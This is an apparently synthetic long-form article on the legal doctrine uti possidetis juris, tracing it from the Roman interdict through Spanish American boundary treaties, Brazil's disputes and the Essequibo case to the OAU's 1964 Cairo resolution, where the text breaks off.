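# Uti possidetis juris from Spanish American independence to the OAU and Yugoslavia

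## What uti possidetis juris means and where the phrase comes from

The border between Mali and Burkina Faso, in West Africa, began as a line inside the French empire. On 1 March 1919 the President of France decreed that six districts of the colony of Upper Senegal and Niger would become a separate colony, Upper Volta. Most of the rest became French Sudan. The line between the two colonies determined which French officials governed which villages. It had no standing in international law because France ruled both sides. In the summer of 1960 the colonies became independent, French Sudan as Mali and Upper Volta under its own name (it became Burkina Faso in 1984), and the line became an international border. Mali puts its length at about 1,300 kilometres, and Burkina Faso at nearly 1,400.

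The rule behind this change is *uti possidetis juris*, under which a new state's borders are the limits its territory had in the former ruler's law on the day of independence. Such a limit starts out as an administrative line, drawn between provinces, colonies or republics so that one ruler could govern them. Later judges quote the statement of the rule in the International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute* (1986). Mali and Burkina Faso had agreed on most of their border and asked the court, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, to find the rest. The five judges wrote that the rule aims above all at respect for the territorial boundaries that exist when a country becomes independent, and that it turns administrative boundaries into full international frontiers. They said its purpose is to prevent "fratricidal struggles" among new states once the colonial power has left.

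Governments first used the rule in Spanish America in the nineteenth century. African governments adopted it in the 1960s, and European lawyers applied it to Yugoslavia in the 1990s. The Latin phrase is far older, and for most of its history it meant nearly the opposite.

### The Roman order

*Uti possidetis* means "as you possess". The words come from an order that the praetor, the Roman magistrate in charge of civil justice, gave to two people disputing a house or a piece of land. Gaius explains the order's purpose in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a student textbook of the second century. If two men each claimed to own the same farm, one had to sue and prove that it was his, while the other didn't have to prove anything. So before they argued about ownership, someone had to decide which man would be the plaintiff and which the defendant. The interdict (a magistrate's order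 forbidding something) settled this by making the man in possession the defendant.

The praetor favoured whoever held the land when he gave the order, unless the holder had taken it from his opponent by force or stealth, or was only there with his opponent's permission. These exceptions applied only between the two opponents, so a man who had violently thrown out a third person could still win against a neighbour who turned up later. The third person had to bring his own case.

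The praetor addressed both men in identical words, forbidding either to use force against the one in possession, without investigating which of them that was. The two then staged an act of violence by agreement, so that one of them must have broken the order, and each wagered a sum that the other was guilty. They also bid against each other for the right to hold the land and take its crops until the case ended. A judge then decided who had been in possession on the day of the order. If the higher bidder lost, he paid his wagers and the amount he had bid, and gave back the land with whatever he had made from it. The loser could still sue for ownership, but he had to do so as plaintiff, which was the harder position.

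Some modern writers claim that the Roman order did more than this. Bartoš (1997), in *Uti Possidetis. Quo Vadis?*, compares it to adverse possession, the common-law doctrine under which a squatter who stays long enough can become the owner, and writes that peaceful possession in Rome could give rise to good title. That is hard to reconcile with Gaius, who treats the interdict as a preliminary to the dispute about ownership. Bartoš adds, more plausibly, that the order put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the occupant out. This was a considerable practical advantage, because a claimant without proof might never sue, and the occupant would come to look very much like an owner.

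### Keeping what one held when the war ended

Early modern European jurists borrowed the phrase for dealings between states, and in the law of war it became a rule for interpreting peace treaties. Suppose two kingdoms fight a war in which one captures a port and the other a valley, and they sign a peace that mentions neither. Under *uti possidetis*, each permanently keeps what it holds. The other way to end a war was to restore the *status quo ante bellum*, with each side returning what it had taken. Henry Wheaton's *Elements of International Law*, a leading nineteenth-century textbook, states roughly that the conqueror had only the use of the land during the fighting, and that the peace extinguished the old sovereign's title. The rule filled gaps in treaties, though most negotiators did specify who got what.

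Two features of the Roman order had disappeared by this point. The praetor would not protect a man who had taken the land from his opponent by force, as a conqueror had done. He also left ownership undecided, but the peace settlement decided it. Bartoš finds that the rule against taking land by force was also missing from the colonial use of the phrase, which European powers relied on to justify land they had seized in Latin America. The wartime meaning rarely applies today, because the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other's territory, and lawyers generally hold that conquest no longer gives title.

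### From possession to paper

The Spanish American republics kept the emphasis on a fixed date but changed what counted on that date. The word *juris*, "of law", marks the change. As the International Court of Justice explained in the Mali case, it gives legal title priority over actual possession. Where a praetor asked who was on the farm, a judge who applies *uti possidetis juris* must determine which province the king's decrees had assigned the land to. A state can therefore win territory on which none of its officials has ever set foot.

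*Title* here means the legal source of a right to territory, such as a decree, a law or a treaty. According to the same judgment, some lawyers use the word only for documents, but in its wider sense it covers both the source of a right and any evidence that the right exists. Title is usually contrasted with *effectivités*, a French term for acts that show a territory was actually governed, such as collecting taxes or policing. Bartoš distinguishes the acts of colonial officials, which can help to show where the colonial line ran, from the acts of the new state after independence, which come too late to create that line but may help to confirm it. If title and *effectivités* conflict, title generally takes precedence.

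The rival rule is *uti possidetis de facto*, under which borders follow the land actually held, and Brazil preferred it. The two versions produce the same border where colonial governors stayed inside their provinces. Often they had not, and Bartoš describes how each new government then chose the reading that suited it. The state that inherited the extra land argued from possession, and its neighbour argued from the decree. In 1930 Guatemala and Honduras signed a treaty naming "the Uti Possidetis of 1821" as the only juridical line between them, but they disagreed about what that meant. According to Ratner's *Drawing a Better Line* (1996), Honduras argued for the legal version and Guatemala for the factual one. The arbitrators looked for administrative control that rested on the will of the Spanish Crown, which Bartoš calls a compromise between the two. The American jurist John Bassett Moore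 had already complained that adding *juris* to the phrase was unnecessary and misleading. Usage has since settled, and the International Court of Justice uses *uti possidetis* alone to mean the version based on title.

One reason to base borders on legal title rather than possession was that the new republics did not possess much of the land they claimed. Under the law of the time, land that belonged to no state was *terra nullius* and open to the first occupier, so a European power could have tried to colonize any unsettled part of South America. The rule removed the legal basis for doing so. The International Court of Justice (1992), in a case between El Salvador and Honduras, quotes an award that the Swiss government made in 1922 between Colombia and Venezuela. According to the award, no land in former Spanish America was legally *terra nullius*. Regions that no Spaniard had ever occupied,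 including those where only indigenous people lived, counted as occupied by the new republics "from the first hour". The 1992 judges concluded that the rule is as much about who has title to territory as about where boundaries lie.

### The date on the photograph

Because administrative boundaries change, the rule needs a *critical date*, the date at which the inherited line is fixed. This is normally the day of independence. France, for example, abolished Upper Volta in 1932, divided it among its neighbours, and re-established it in 1947 with the boundaries it had when it was abolished. If France had left West Africa in 1940, there would have been no Upper Volta to inherit a boundary. The International Court of Justice compared the result to a photograph of the territory at the critical date, and wrote that the rule "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". Earlier boundaries matter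 only as evidence of the last one. The judges also treated French law only as evidence of where the boundary was on that date, not as law that bound them.

In that case Burkina Faso proposed using the dates in 1960 when the two countries became independent. Mali proposed dates in early 1959, when the French authorities had last exercised their power over administrative organisation. Both then conceded that the choice made no practical difference, because nobody had moved the boundary between the 1959 and 1960 dates.

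The choice of critical date can make a large difference elsewhere. Eritrea was an Italian colony until British forces drove the Italians out in 1941. Italy formally gave it up in 1947, it entered a federation with Ethiopia in 1952, and Ethiopia annexed it in 1962. Bartoš points out that any of these years could serve as the critical date. If the date is before 1952, Eritrea was a distinct territory with its own boundaries, and its later independence looks like a return to that status. If the date is 1962, independence looks more like secession from Ethiopia, and it is doubtful whether the rule applies at all.

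### A different rule from territorial integrity

*Uti possidetis juris* is a way of finding out where a new border runs. People often confuse it with territorial integrity, the rule that existing states may not take each other's land by force. Bartoš calls the two related but not synonymous. The difference is easiest to see where only one applies. France and Spain settled their border in the Pyrenees by treaty in the seventeenth century, with no colonial line behind it, so *uti possidetis juris* has no bearing there. Yet territorial integrity still bars Spain from seizing a French valley, just as it bars Mali from seizing a Burkinabe one. Two new neighbours can also sincerely promise never to touch each other's territory and still not know which territory is whose, because territorial integrity protects a border only once there is one.

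Another related rule covers borders between colonies of different empires. These borders were already international frontiers, and the International Court of Justice noted that new states must respect them under the general law of state succession, whether or not this is called *uti possidetis*. The distinctive effect of *uti possidetis* is on lines that were not previously international frontiers. It does not settle who may have a state. Ratner describes international law as containing neither a blanket right to secede nor a blanket prohibition.

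The rule is also a default that states may replace by agreement. Ratner cites the international lawyer Marcelo Kohen for this view and gives many examples of governments or voters departing from the old lines. Bolivia and Peru agreed in an 1831 treaty to exchange land where this would make the border more exact and natural. The British part of Togo joined Ghana. In the British Cameroons, the north voted to join Nigeria and the south to join the formerly French Cameroon. Judicial practice is consistent with this view. Sumner reviewed the land boundary cases decided by the International Court of Justice and found that no single ground settled them all, but that the court gave preference to treaties first, then *uti possidetis*, then effective control.

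Lawyers disagree about how strong a default uti possidetis is. The judges in the Mali case called it a general principle, connected with independence "wherever it occurs". But both governments had asked for a decision based on the borders inherited from colonisation, and the judges wrote that they did not need to show the principle was firmly established. Bartoš would apply it only as a guideline, and only where the states concerned consent. The disagreement matters in practice only when a neighbour refuses to accept the old border.

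### Convention and focal point

Most neighbours did accept the old line, at least in principle, and two ideas from outside the law help in thinking about why. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. Driving on the right is the standard example, because driving on the left would work equally well but no driver gains by switching alone. A *focal point* is the option that parties choose because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city and have no working phones may both walk to the main railway station, even if neither particularly likes it, because each guesses that the other will think of it too.

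An old provincial boundary is like a railway station in that it is already on the maps and both governments know it. The comparison with driving is looser, because a government may care very much which side of a river it gets, while drivers do not mind which side of the road they use.

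## How Spanish American republics turned provincial limits into borders

Two governments can use an old provincial boundary only if both can locate it, and in Spanish America they often couldn't. In *Memorandum on Uti Possidetis*, Moore (1913) reviewed a century of treaties and concluded that when the colonies had finished breaking away from Spain, the new republics had not agreed on a single boundary line, much less marked one on the ground. He had a motive for playing down the rule, because he was writing for an arbitration between Costa Rica and Panama and arguing against lawyers who had based an earlier Colombian case on it. But he printed the relevant articles at length, so readers can check his conclusion.

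### Several maps of one empire

Spain governed its American possessions through four viceroyalties (New Spain, or Mexico; New Granada, also known as Santa Fe; Peru; and Buenos Aires) and seven captaincies-general, including Guatemala, Venezuela, Chile and Cuba. A viceroy ruled a huge area in the king's name, and a captain-general ruled a smaller one, often with an exposed coast to defend. An *audiencia* was a high court that also took part in government, and its district was called an *audiencia* too. In the eighteenth century the Crown added intendancies, smaller districts whose officials managed revenue and local administration. Church dioceses also had limits, and when the King of Spain arbitrated between Honduras and Nicaragua in 1906, he treated the extent of the Church's authority as proof of how far civil authority had extended.

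Spanish colonial districts overlapped because they served different purposes. Lorente Sariñena (2016), in *Uti possidetis, ita domini eritis*, gives the example of a stretch of the Honduran coast that came under the captain-general of Cuba because only Havana could control those waters. If uti possidetis applied strictly, Cuba's territorial sea would now reach the beaches of Honduras. Colombia has relied for over a century on a royal order of 1803 concerning the San Andrés islands and part of the Mosquito Coast, on the Caribbean side of Central America. The order separated them from Guatemala and made them "dependent" on New Granada, which might have meant transferring the land itself or only the duty of defending it. Lorente Sariñena complains that the governments in the dispute have shown little interest in what "dependent" meant in 1803.

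Some colonial provinces had no defined limit on one side. When Philip II set up the audiencia of Quito in 1563, he listed the towns it would include to the north and south and made the ocean its western limit. To the east he put only "provinces as yet unpacified or undiscovered". Ecuador and Peru later spent well over a century disputing which of them had inherited those provinces.

When the French president, Émile Loubet, drew a border between Colombia and Costa Rica in 1900, he cited more than twenty royal instruments, dated from 1513 to 1805. Lorente Sariñena comments that such documents contradict one another regardless of date, rank or authority. The old monarchy's judges had ways of reconciling them that a modern arbitrator doesn't share. The Crown had also granted powers over towns and people more than it had divided territory. So two republics could appeal in good faith to "the colonial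 line" and mean different lines. The Chilean jurist Alejandro Álvarez, whom Moore quotes, knew of cases in which three countries claimed the same land this way.

### The texts from 1811 to 1848

Lawyers usually say the republics adopted the rule at independence. Lorente Sariñena calls the idea that they divided the land by the monarchy's old boundaries "largely a retrospective fiction", which later governments and their lawyers projected back onto the 1810s. The early documents give her view considerable support.

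After Spain's government collapsed in 1808, power in much of Spanish America passed to towns and provinces, which wrote the first constitutions. The constitution of Quito (1812) united "eight free provinces" and did not mention the old limits. In the constitution of Popayán (1814), in what is now Colombia, the drafters listed the province's towns and named the "barbarian" Andaquíes nations as its eastern neighbour. Cartagena's constitution of 1812 is the clearest example, because it took nearly the opposite position to *uti possidetis juris*. Its drafters knew that the Crown had awarded the islands in the Magdalena River to one neighbouring province, but they wanted a general congress to reopen the matter on the grounds that the king's laws had rested on ignorance of the facts. However, five provinces of New Granada had signed a federal compact in 1811 that guaranteed each of them the "integrity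 and inviolability of its territories", without defining those territories.

The first text that later writers regularly cite is the fundamental law of 1819. A congress at Angostura, in Venezuela, united Venezuela and New Granada as the Republic of Colombia, which historians call Gran Colombia. The congress gave the new state the territory of the old captaincy-general and the old viceroyalty, put its area at 115,000 square leagues, and left the exact boundaries to be fixed in better times. Mexico and the Central American federation defined their territory in the same way in their constitutions of 1824. The drafters claimed the old units whole, but they gave no method for locating the boundaries and did not use the phrase *uti possidetis juris*.

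The phrase was already in use by April 1823, when Pedro Gual, Gran Colombia's foreign secretary, told its congress that his government had proposed "the uti possidetis of 1810" as the boundary rule for a planned American confederation. This is evidence against the view that later lawyers invented the rule. But the proposal was not adopted. When delegates met at Panama in 1826, they promised to guarantee one another's territory only after each pair of neighbours had settled its boundary by treaty. Kohen's *La contribución de América Latina al desarrollo progresivo del Derecho Internacional* follows an Argentine jurist in listing Panama among the places where governments formulated the rule, but the articles Moore prints don't support this. Also in 1826, Gual's successor, Revenga, reported that Colombia's instructions for the border with Peru gave special attention to "the most convenient,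 clear and natural frontiers", which suggests that the government did not feel bound by the viceroys' limits.

Colombia and Peru then fought a war. To settle their dispute, they recognized in a treaty of 22 September 1829 that their limits were those of the old viceroyalties of New Granada and Peru before independence, with only such variations as both found convenient. They also agreed to exchange small pieces of land to make the line more natural. Venezuela, which was leaving Gran Colombia, claimed in its 1830 constitution everything known as the captaincy-general of Venezuela "previously to the political changes of 1810". New Granada adopted a similar article in 1832.

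Bolivia and Peru moved more slowly. In their 1831 treaty, which provided for exchanges of land, they agreed to respect the "existing" boundaries, wherever they then ran, until a commission had mapped the frontier. But in December 1848 a new treaty required the commissioners to re-establish the "ancient landmarks", and both governments promised not to ask each other for land, either as a transfer or as compensation. On 8 February that year, delegates from Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador, New Granada and Peru had signed a treaty at Lima declaring that the republics had a perfect right to the boundaries of the viceroyalties, captaincies-general or presidencies as they stood at independence from Spain. (A presidency was an audiencia district under its own president, such as Quito.) If the experts marking out the line could not agree, or a government rejected their work, the dispute would go to arbitration.

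Lorente Sariñena is right about the rule but somewhat too critical of the idea behind it. Governments claimed the old units as wholes from 1819 onwards. Neighbours began to treat the limits of those units as binding on one border in 1829, and a group of states declared this a general principle only in 1848. She dates the idea's first appearance in Ecuador's constitutions to 1852, but one of her own notes quotes the 1845 constitution, whose drafters already claimed all the provinces of the "ancient Kingdom and Presidency of Quito".

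### Why there are two dates

South American governments use the provincial limits of 1810, and Central American governments use those of 1821. Kohen explains that the Spanish colonies of South America began to disobey the royal authorities in 1810, while Central America declared independence in 1821. It did so as a single federation, which had broken up into the present states by 1839, and those states kept 1821 as their common date. Honduras and Nicaragua wrote that date into their arbitration treaty of 1894, and tribunals used it again for Central American borders in 1933 and 1992.

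Neither date fitted Peru, where royal armies held out until the battle of Ayacucho in 1824. At Lima the Peruvian delegate proposed "the uti possidetis of 1824". Most of the other delegates answered that a battle could not create new rights over boundaries. They held that a republic's territorial rights came from the last Spanish orders in force when independence was declared, and from treaties made since. The delegates avoided the quarrel in the final treaty by referring to "the time of the independence" without naming a year.

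In 1812 the Spanish parliament adopted a constitution that reorganised local government, including in the parts of America that were still loyal. Those reforms count as colonial law if the date used to fix the borders is 1821, but not if it is 1810. Lorente Sariñena thinks the earlier date owes more to national mythology than to law, since most of the territories that use it were not fully independent in 1810.

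The Lima treaty provided separately that states that had split from another republic would keep the boundaries they had recognised when they were founded. Ecuador's border with New Granada came from a law that Gran Colombia's congress passed in June 1824 to separate two of its own departments. That line became an international border in the same way as those that Spanish kings had drawn.

### Keeping Europe out

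The rule served two purposes, and the republics' lawyers put the one concerning Europe first. Yusuf (2013), then a judge on the International Court of Justice, explains the legal gap in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*. When the republics became independent, international law recognised five ways of acquiring territory: occupying land without an owner, holding it for a long time, receiving it by treaty, gaining it through natural growth such as silting, and conquering it. None of these covered a colony that became a state, so a European government could argue that Spain's claim to unsettled land had lapsed when Spanish rule ended.

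The republics had reason to fear foreign intervention. Britain removed the Argentine authorities from the Falkland Islands, or Malvinas, in the early 1830s. The Lima congress met because of reports that General Juan José Flores, a former president of Ecuador, was organising an expedition in Spain to retake the country. In the treaty of 1848, the republics stated that they would never recognise the right of any foreign nation or indigenous tribe to dispute their territory.

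The Swiss government gave the fullest account of this reasoning much later. In 1881 Colombia and Venezuela had asked the King of Spain to find the line of 1810 between them, and his widow, as regent, gave an award ten years later. They then disagreed about carrying it out and turned to the Swiss Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet. In its award, which *The Swiss Decision in the Boundary Dispute Between Colombia and Venezuela* dates to 24 March 1922, the council ordered the two countries to take over the stretches where the line was already settled without waiting for the rest. The award counted unsettled land as already occupied, on the ground that the republics had agreed that each such region went to the successor of the Spanish province to which royal orders had attached it. Settlements and encroachments on the wrong side of the line therefore had no legal effect, whether made by neighbours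 or by Europeans.

This had a weakness as a defence against Europe, because Britain and France were not parties to the republics' understanding. According to Kohen, most European jurists did not accept *uti possidetis* as law until the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment. The Swiss were also writing a century later, and the common understanding they described is hard to find in the documents of the 1810s.

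### Limits between the republics

The second purpose was to give neighbours a border, or at least an agreed way of arguing about one. In 1855 Argentina and Chile recognised the limits they had possessed in 1810, put off deciding where these ran, ruled out violence, and promised arbitration if talks failed. Settling the border took decades of negotiation and several arbitrations, and by the end, as the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo observed, claims of right had given way to practical arrangements. Guatemala and Honduras agreed in 1895 to weigh old documents by their age and legal force, and to count possession only where it was "just, legal, and well founded". Guatemala had, however, agreed with Mexico in 1882 to use actual possession as the general guide.

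Colonial documents could not settle the whole border between Colombia and Venezuela in the Spanish award of 1891. The regent divided the border into six sections. The parties had already settled two of them, and in two more the documents agreed. For most of the rest she relied on royal warrants, governors' letters, maps and a Jesuit report. But the last stretch, near the upper Orinoco, depended on a royal warrant of 1768 that she found unclear. She gave that land to Venezuela because Venezuelans had settled it in good faith and the rivers made a convenient line. She could do this only because the two governments had widened her powers in 1886. Their original treaty required her to decide from the decrees.

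### Why Brazil insisted on possession

Brazil had been Portuguese, so its borders with the Spanish-speaking republics had separated two empires. The Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494 originally divided them along a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Nobody could say where the line ran, because there was no agreed length for a league or a degree, and both empires had expanded past it. Moore remarks that Portugal would have lost part of Brazil under one reading, and Spain would have lost the Philippines under another. In 1750 the two crowns abandoned the line and agreed that each should keep what it held, apart from some exchanges. They revised the arrangement in 1777 but never marked the frontier.

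The republics maintained that these treaties were still in force at independence and that they set the borders with Brazil. The Brazilian government replied that a war between Spain and Portugal in 1801 had ended the treaty of 1777, and that the peace which followed had not revived it. If so, no document bound both sides, and only possession could determine the border. Brazil's foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, accepted that *uti possidetis juris* made sense among the former Spanish colonies, since one king had drawn all their limits. He rejected its use against Brazil because the King of Spain had no power to legislate for Portuguese land, an argument that is hard to fault in law.

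Possession also suited Brazil, whose Portuguese settlers had pushed far to the west, but its governments did not apply the principle everywhere. They relied on the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713 in the dispute with France over the border of French Guiana. In the dispute with Britain over British Guiana, they relied on the treaties of 1750 and 1777, arguing that the war had disrupted these only in the south. When Britain occupied the Atlantic island of Trindade in 1895, Brazil cited a 1782 order in which the British Admiralty had told its officer to hand the island back to Portugal. Nobody was living there, so an argument from possession would have been useless. Kohen takes this to mean that Brazil and its neighbours agreed in theory, since both put title first and turned to possession only where title was missing. That is a fair account of the Brazilian briefs, but it explains less about why Brazil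 found title missing in the places where its own people had advanced.

Most of the neighbours conceded to Brazil between 1851 and 1867, when Uruguay, Peru, Venezuela, Paraguay, Argentina and Bolivia signed treaties with it that took *uti possidetis* as the basis for the border. Only Argentina recorded a reservation. In a discussion of islands in the River Uruguay, its negotiator refused to recognise any possession that did not follow from sovereignty over the riverbank.

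### Where the rule settled little

When Gran Colombia broke up, Ecuador inherited the old border dispute with Peru. Both countries could accept the treaty of 1829 and still disagree about what it meant, because the viceroyalties' limits had shifted before independence. In 1860 Peru cited a royal decree of 1802 to support its claim to Quijos and Canelos, east of the Andes, where Ecuador had been pledging land to its British creditors. Ecuador's government cancelled the pledge and accepted the limits in the decree, but reserved two years to prove a better title. In 1887 the two countries asked the King of Spain to decide the dispute, without giving him any rule to apply, but he never ruled on it. In 1913 Moore put the disputed land at two-thirds of all the territory Ecuador claimed. The two armies fought as late as 1995, and the governments settled the last of the border in 1998.

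In the War of the Pacific (1879–1883) the rule hardly mattered. Chile and Bolivia had been disputing a strip of the Atacama desert two degrees of latitude deep, and none of the four treaties they made about it between 1866 and 1875 stated a general principle. Chile won the war and took Bolivia's entire coast, along with the Peruvian province of Tarapacá, which it had never claimed as a colonial inheritance. In 1883, while the war was ending, Peru's representative joined those of several other republics at Caracas in a semi-official protocol that upheld "uti possidetis in 1810" and rejected the right of conquest. Chile did not sign. Peru had previously argued for 1824 at Lima. Moore concluded that governments began to care about the date when they feared losing land by force and wanted a rule that they could accuse an invader of breaking. This explanation fits Peru well, but the timing doesn't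 quite work in general, because Argentina and Chile had named 1810 in 1855.

The principle failed worst in the Chaco, a dry plain between Bolivia and Paraguay. Bolivia claimed it as heir to the audiencia of Charcas, and Paraguay as heir to the colonial province of the same name. In 1888 Argentina and Bolivia drew a provisional line through part of the region and noted that Bolivia still had to come to terms with Paraguay. It never did, and the two countries went to war in 1932. Tens of thousands of soldiers died. According to Kohen, the other American republics declared that they would not recognise territorial gains made by force. But the 1938 peace treaty was much closer to the older, wartime meaning of *uti possidetis*, since it left most of the Chaco to Paraguay, whose army had occupied it.

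### The Essequibo

One large dispute over a colonial limit is still before the International Court of Justice. Venezuela claims the land west of the Essequibo River, about two-thirds of Guyana, as part of the captaincy-general it inherited in 1810. Venezuela faces the same difficulty that the republics faced with Brazil, because Guyana was a British colony and Spanish decrees did not bind Britain. After the explorer Robert Schomburgk surveyed a line for Britain in 1835, Venezuela protested, and in 1897 the two governments agreed to arbitrate. On 3 October 1899 the tribunal gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco and gave Britain most of the rest.

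The judges therefore have to decide whether that award is valid, and may never need to determine where the captaincy-general ended. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* that the tribunal was unanimous, that a joint commission marked the line on the ground, and that Venezuela signed an agreement accepting it in 1905. Venezuela rejected the award in 1962. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*, it relied on a 1944 memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, one of its lawyers in the arbitration, who wrote that political pressure and a private deal had produced the result. Guyana's lawyers answer that nothing corroborates his account. A commission set up by a 1966 treaty failed to find a practical settlement, and after decades of United Nations mediation Guyana went to the court in 2018.

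Guyana's strongest point is probably that Venezuela accepted the line for sixty years. *Venezuela to ICJ*, in the Orinoco Tribune, which takes Venezuela's side, reports that the Venezuelan attorney general, Arianny Seijó, told the judges that later conduct cannot validate an award obtained by fraud. She added that a country ruined by war could not have challenged the British navy.

The hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that a final ruling is expected early in 2027. Venezuela may well ignore it. The interim government, which has run the country since American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, has kept up the claim, denies that the court has jurisdiction, and wants direct talks, according to 24 Chasa's *Венецуела*, a Bulgarian version of a Reuters report. Venezuelan voters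 also rejected the court's jurisdiction in a 2023 referendum. The ruling will bind both countries, but the court cannot enforce it itself and must depend on the Security Council.

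## The Organisation of African Unity's Cairo resolution of 1964

African nationalists at first rejected the colonial borders. In December 1958, political parties, trade unions and liberation movements met in Accra, Ghana, for the All-African People's Conference. In a resolution that Yusuf quotes, they denounced "the artificial frontiers drawn by imperialist powers to divide the peoples of Africa". They objected most to frontiers that split an ethnic group, and called for these to be abolished or adjusted "at an early date". In 1964, African heads of state met in Cairo and pledged to respect the colonial borders.

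The Accra demand reflected a common view among African nationalists. According to *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders* (1967), dislike of the borders was a constant theme of anticolonial nationalism, because nationalists blamed the borders for destroying an older African unity. But most of the people at Accra came from territories that were still colonies, and they had no frontiers of their own to defend. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 alone, and party leaders who had denounced the colonial borders were now governing within them.

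### The debate at Addis Ababa

In May 1963 the leaders of about thirty independent states met in Addis Ababa to found the Organisation of African Unity (OAU). The African Union, which succeeded the OAU, reprinted their speeches in its *AU Echo* (2023). Hardly any of the leaders defended the way Europeans had drawn the borders, which the host, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, called "artificial and arbitrary", but they disagreed about what to do about them.

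Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, said that almost every African state had a frontier problem with a neighbour. He warned that this "fatal relic of colonialism" would lead to war as the new states industrialised, as had happened in Europe. He proposed making the existing boundaries "obsolete and superfluous", rather than moving them, by creating a continental government with a common defence, foreign policy, currency and citizenship.

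Most of the others wanted to keep the states they had. Philibert Tsiranana of Madagascar said he could be somewhat objective because his country was an island and shared no borders. He argued that if race, religion or language determined boundaries, several African states would disappear, and none would agree to that. He added that his people had only recently won their independence and would not support even a loose confederation.

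Modibo Keita of Mali also defended the colonial borders, although Mali's constitution allowed it to give up some or all of its sovereignty to an African union. He asked the other leaders to accept Africa as it was and renounce all territorial claims, to avoid creating a "black imperialism". He wanted a non-aggression pact to guarantee the present frontiers. He also argued that colonial rule had allowed nations to form, even though it had divided Africa. About ten peoples lived in Mali, and several of them also lived in neighbouring countries. If Mali had to be a nation of Mandinka, Fulani or Songhai alone, he said, it would have "plenty of problems" with its neighbours. Three months earlier he had signed a boundary treaty with Mauritania.

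In 1963 Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, Nigeria's prime minister, gave the example of a single people whom the colonial powers had divided among Guinea, Mali, Sierra Leone and Liberia. He thought this unfortunate, but he said the separate units had existed for more than sixty years and any government that ignored them might bring trouble to the continent. Nigeria therefore recognised every existing boundary in Africa. A Liberian delegate, J. Rudolph Grimes, had already taken a similar position at a conference of independent states in June 1960.

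Aden Abdulla Osman, the president of Somalia, disagreed. His republic had been formed from a British and an Italian territory, but he counted another one and a half million Somalis under Ethiopian, French and British rule. He said that Somalia's borders cut through pastureland along their whole length, so nomads had to cross the borders with their herds. In the Northern Frontier District of Kenya, which was still a British colony, a commission had found that 87 per cent of the inhabitants favoured joining Somalia. Osman argued that leaving the borders alone would mean condoning what every leader in the room knew to be unjust. He asked for self-determination in the Somali areas and promised to accept whatever their people decided.

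Ethiopia's prime minister, Aklilou Habte-Wold, replied at once that a treaty already governed the border and only its marking on the ground was unfinished. He argued that if Africans began to redraw the map by language or religion, many states would cease to exist, and Ethiopia would have historical claims of its own, including on Somalia. It was therefore in everyone's interest to respect the colonial frontiers, "whether they are good or bad". This appeal to African states' shared exposure to territorial claims probably did more to win support for the old borders than any legal doctrine.

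The leaders signed the OAU's Charter on 25 May. In Article III, paragraph 3, they promised to respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of each state, but did not mention colonial borders or the date of independence. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian scholar who later became the United Nations secretary-general, regretted that the Charter had no African version of *uti possidetis*. Yusuf quotes his finding that nobody at Addis Ababa had explicitly cited the Latin American precedent in the preparatory work or the opening speeches. Boutros-Ghali suspected that some delegates feared the principle would not win unanimous approval, or that critics would call it a ratification of the Berlin treaty of 1885, in which European powers had set rules for claiming African territory.

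### Katanga, the Sahara and the Ogaden

By then the leaders had seen a struggle over inherited territory in the Congo. On 11 July 1960, eleven days after independence, the country's richest mining province, Katanga, declared itself a separate state under Moïse Tshombe. Belgium, the former colonial ruler, gave him officers and other support. United Nations troops ended the secession only in January 1963. Many African governments took this as proof that outsiders would use local divisions to regain control of a newly independent country.

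Algeria and Morocco went to war in October 1963, within five months of the OAU's founding. Morocco claimed land in the Sahara that France had governed as part of Algeria. In July 1961, during Algeria's war of independence, the head of its provisional government had promised in a secret agreement to negotiate over the border later. Morocco published the agreement once the fighting started. Tunisia offered to mediate, but *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders* explains that neither side wanted this, because Morocco resented Tunisia's early recognition of Mauritania, which Morocco also claimed, and Algeria resented Tunisia's claims to part of the Sahara.

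The two countries agreed to a ceasefire at Bamako on 30 October, and in November the OAU's ministers set up a special commission on the dispute. The commission was still drafting recommendations in September 1964, according to an archive entry from the Organization of African Unity (1964).

The Somali dispute then turned violent. Ethiopia and Kenya had made a defence agreement, and the Soviet Union had promised Somalia enough aid to build an army of 20,000 men. In January and February 1964, fighting broke out at many points along the 900-mile border between Ethiopia and Somalia. Some of it involved regular soldiers, and some involved Somali rebels in the Ogaden, the Somali-speaking region of eastern Ethiopia. *Fighting in Border Dispute* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1964) reports that Ethiopia claimed to have killed 400 Somalis in a week and lost 30 soldiers, but Somalia put its own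 dead at 14.

The OAU's foreign ministers, meeting in Dar es Salaam, called for a ceasefire, which took effect on 16 February but broke down in March. Sudan then brought the two foreign ministers to Khartoum, where they agreed to withdraw their troops 10 to 15 kilometres from the border. A joint commission reported at the end of May that both armies had done so.

Neither government changed its position on where the border should be. In the Organization of African Unity's *CM/Res. 16 (II)*, from the Lagos meeting of February 1964, the ministers asked Ethiopia and Somalia to negotiate with due respect for Article III, paragraph 3, of the Charter. This wording favoured Ethiopia, which held the land and so could more easily keep a promise to respect territorial integrity. In a separate resolution, *Dispute Between Somalia and Kenya* (1964), they warned that border incidents between those two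 countries might also lead to hostilities.

### The text, clause by clause

The heads of state met in Cairo from 17 to 21 July 1964 and adopted twenty-four resolutions, collected in the Organization of African Unity's *Resolutions Adopted by the First Ordinary Session of the Assembly* (1964). The sixteenth, AHG/Res. 16(I), is titled "Border Disputes among African States" and has six introductory clauses and two operative ones.

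The leaders began by calling border problems "a grave and permanent" source of disagreement, whereas Nkrumah had expected them to disappear once Africa united.

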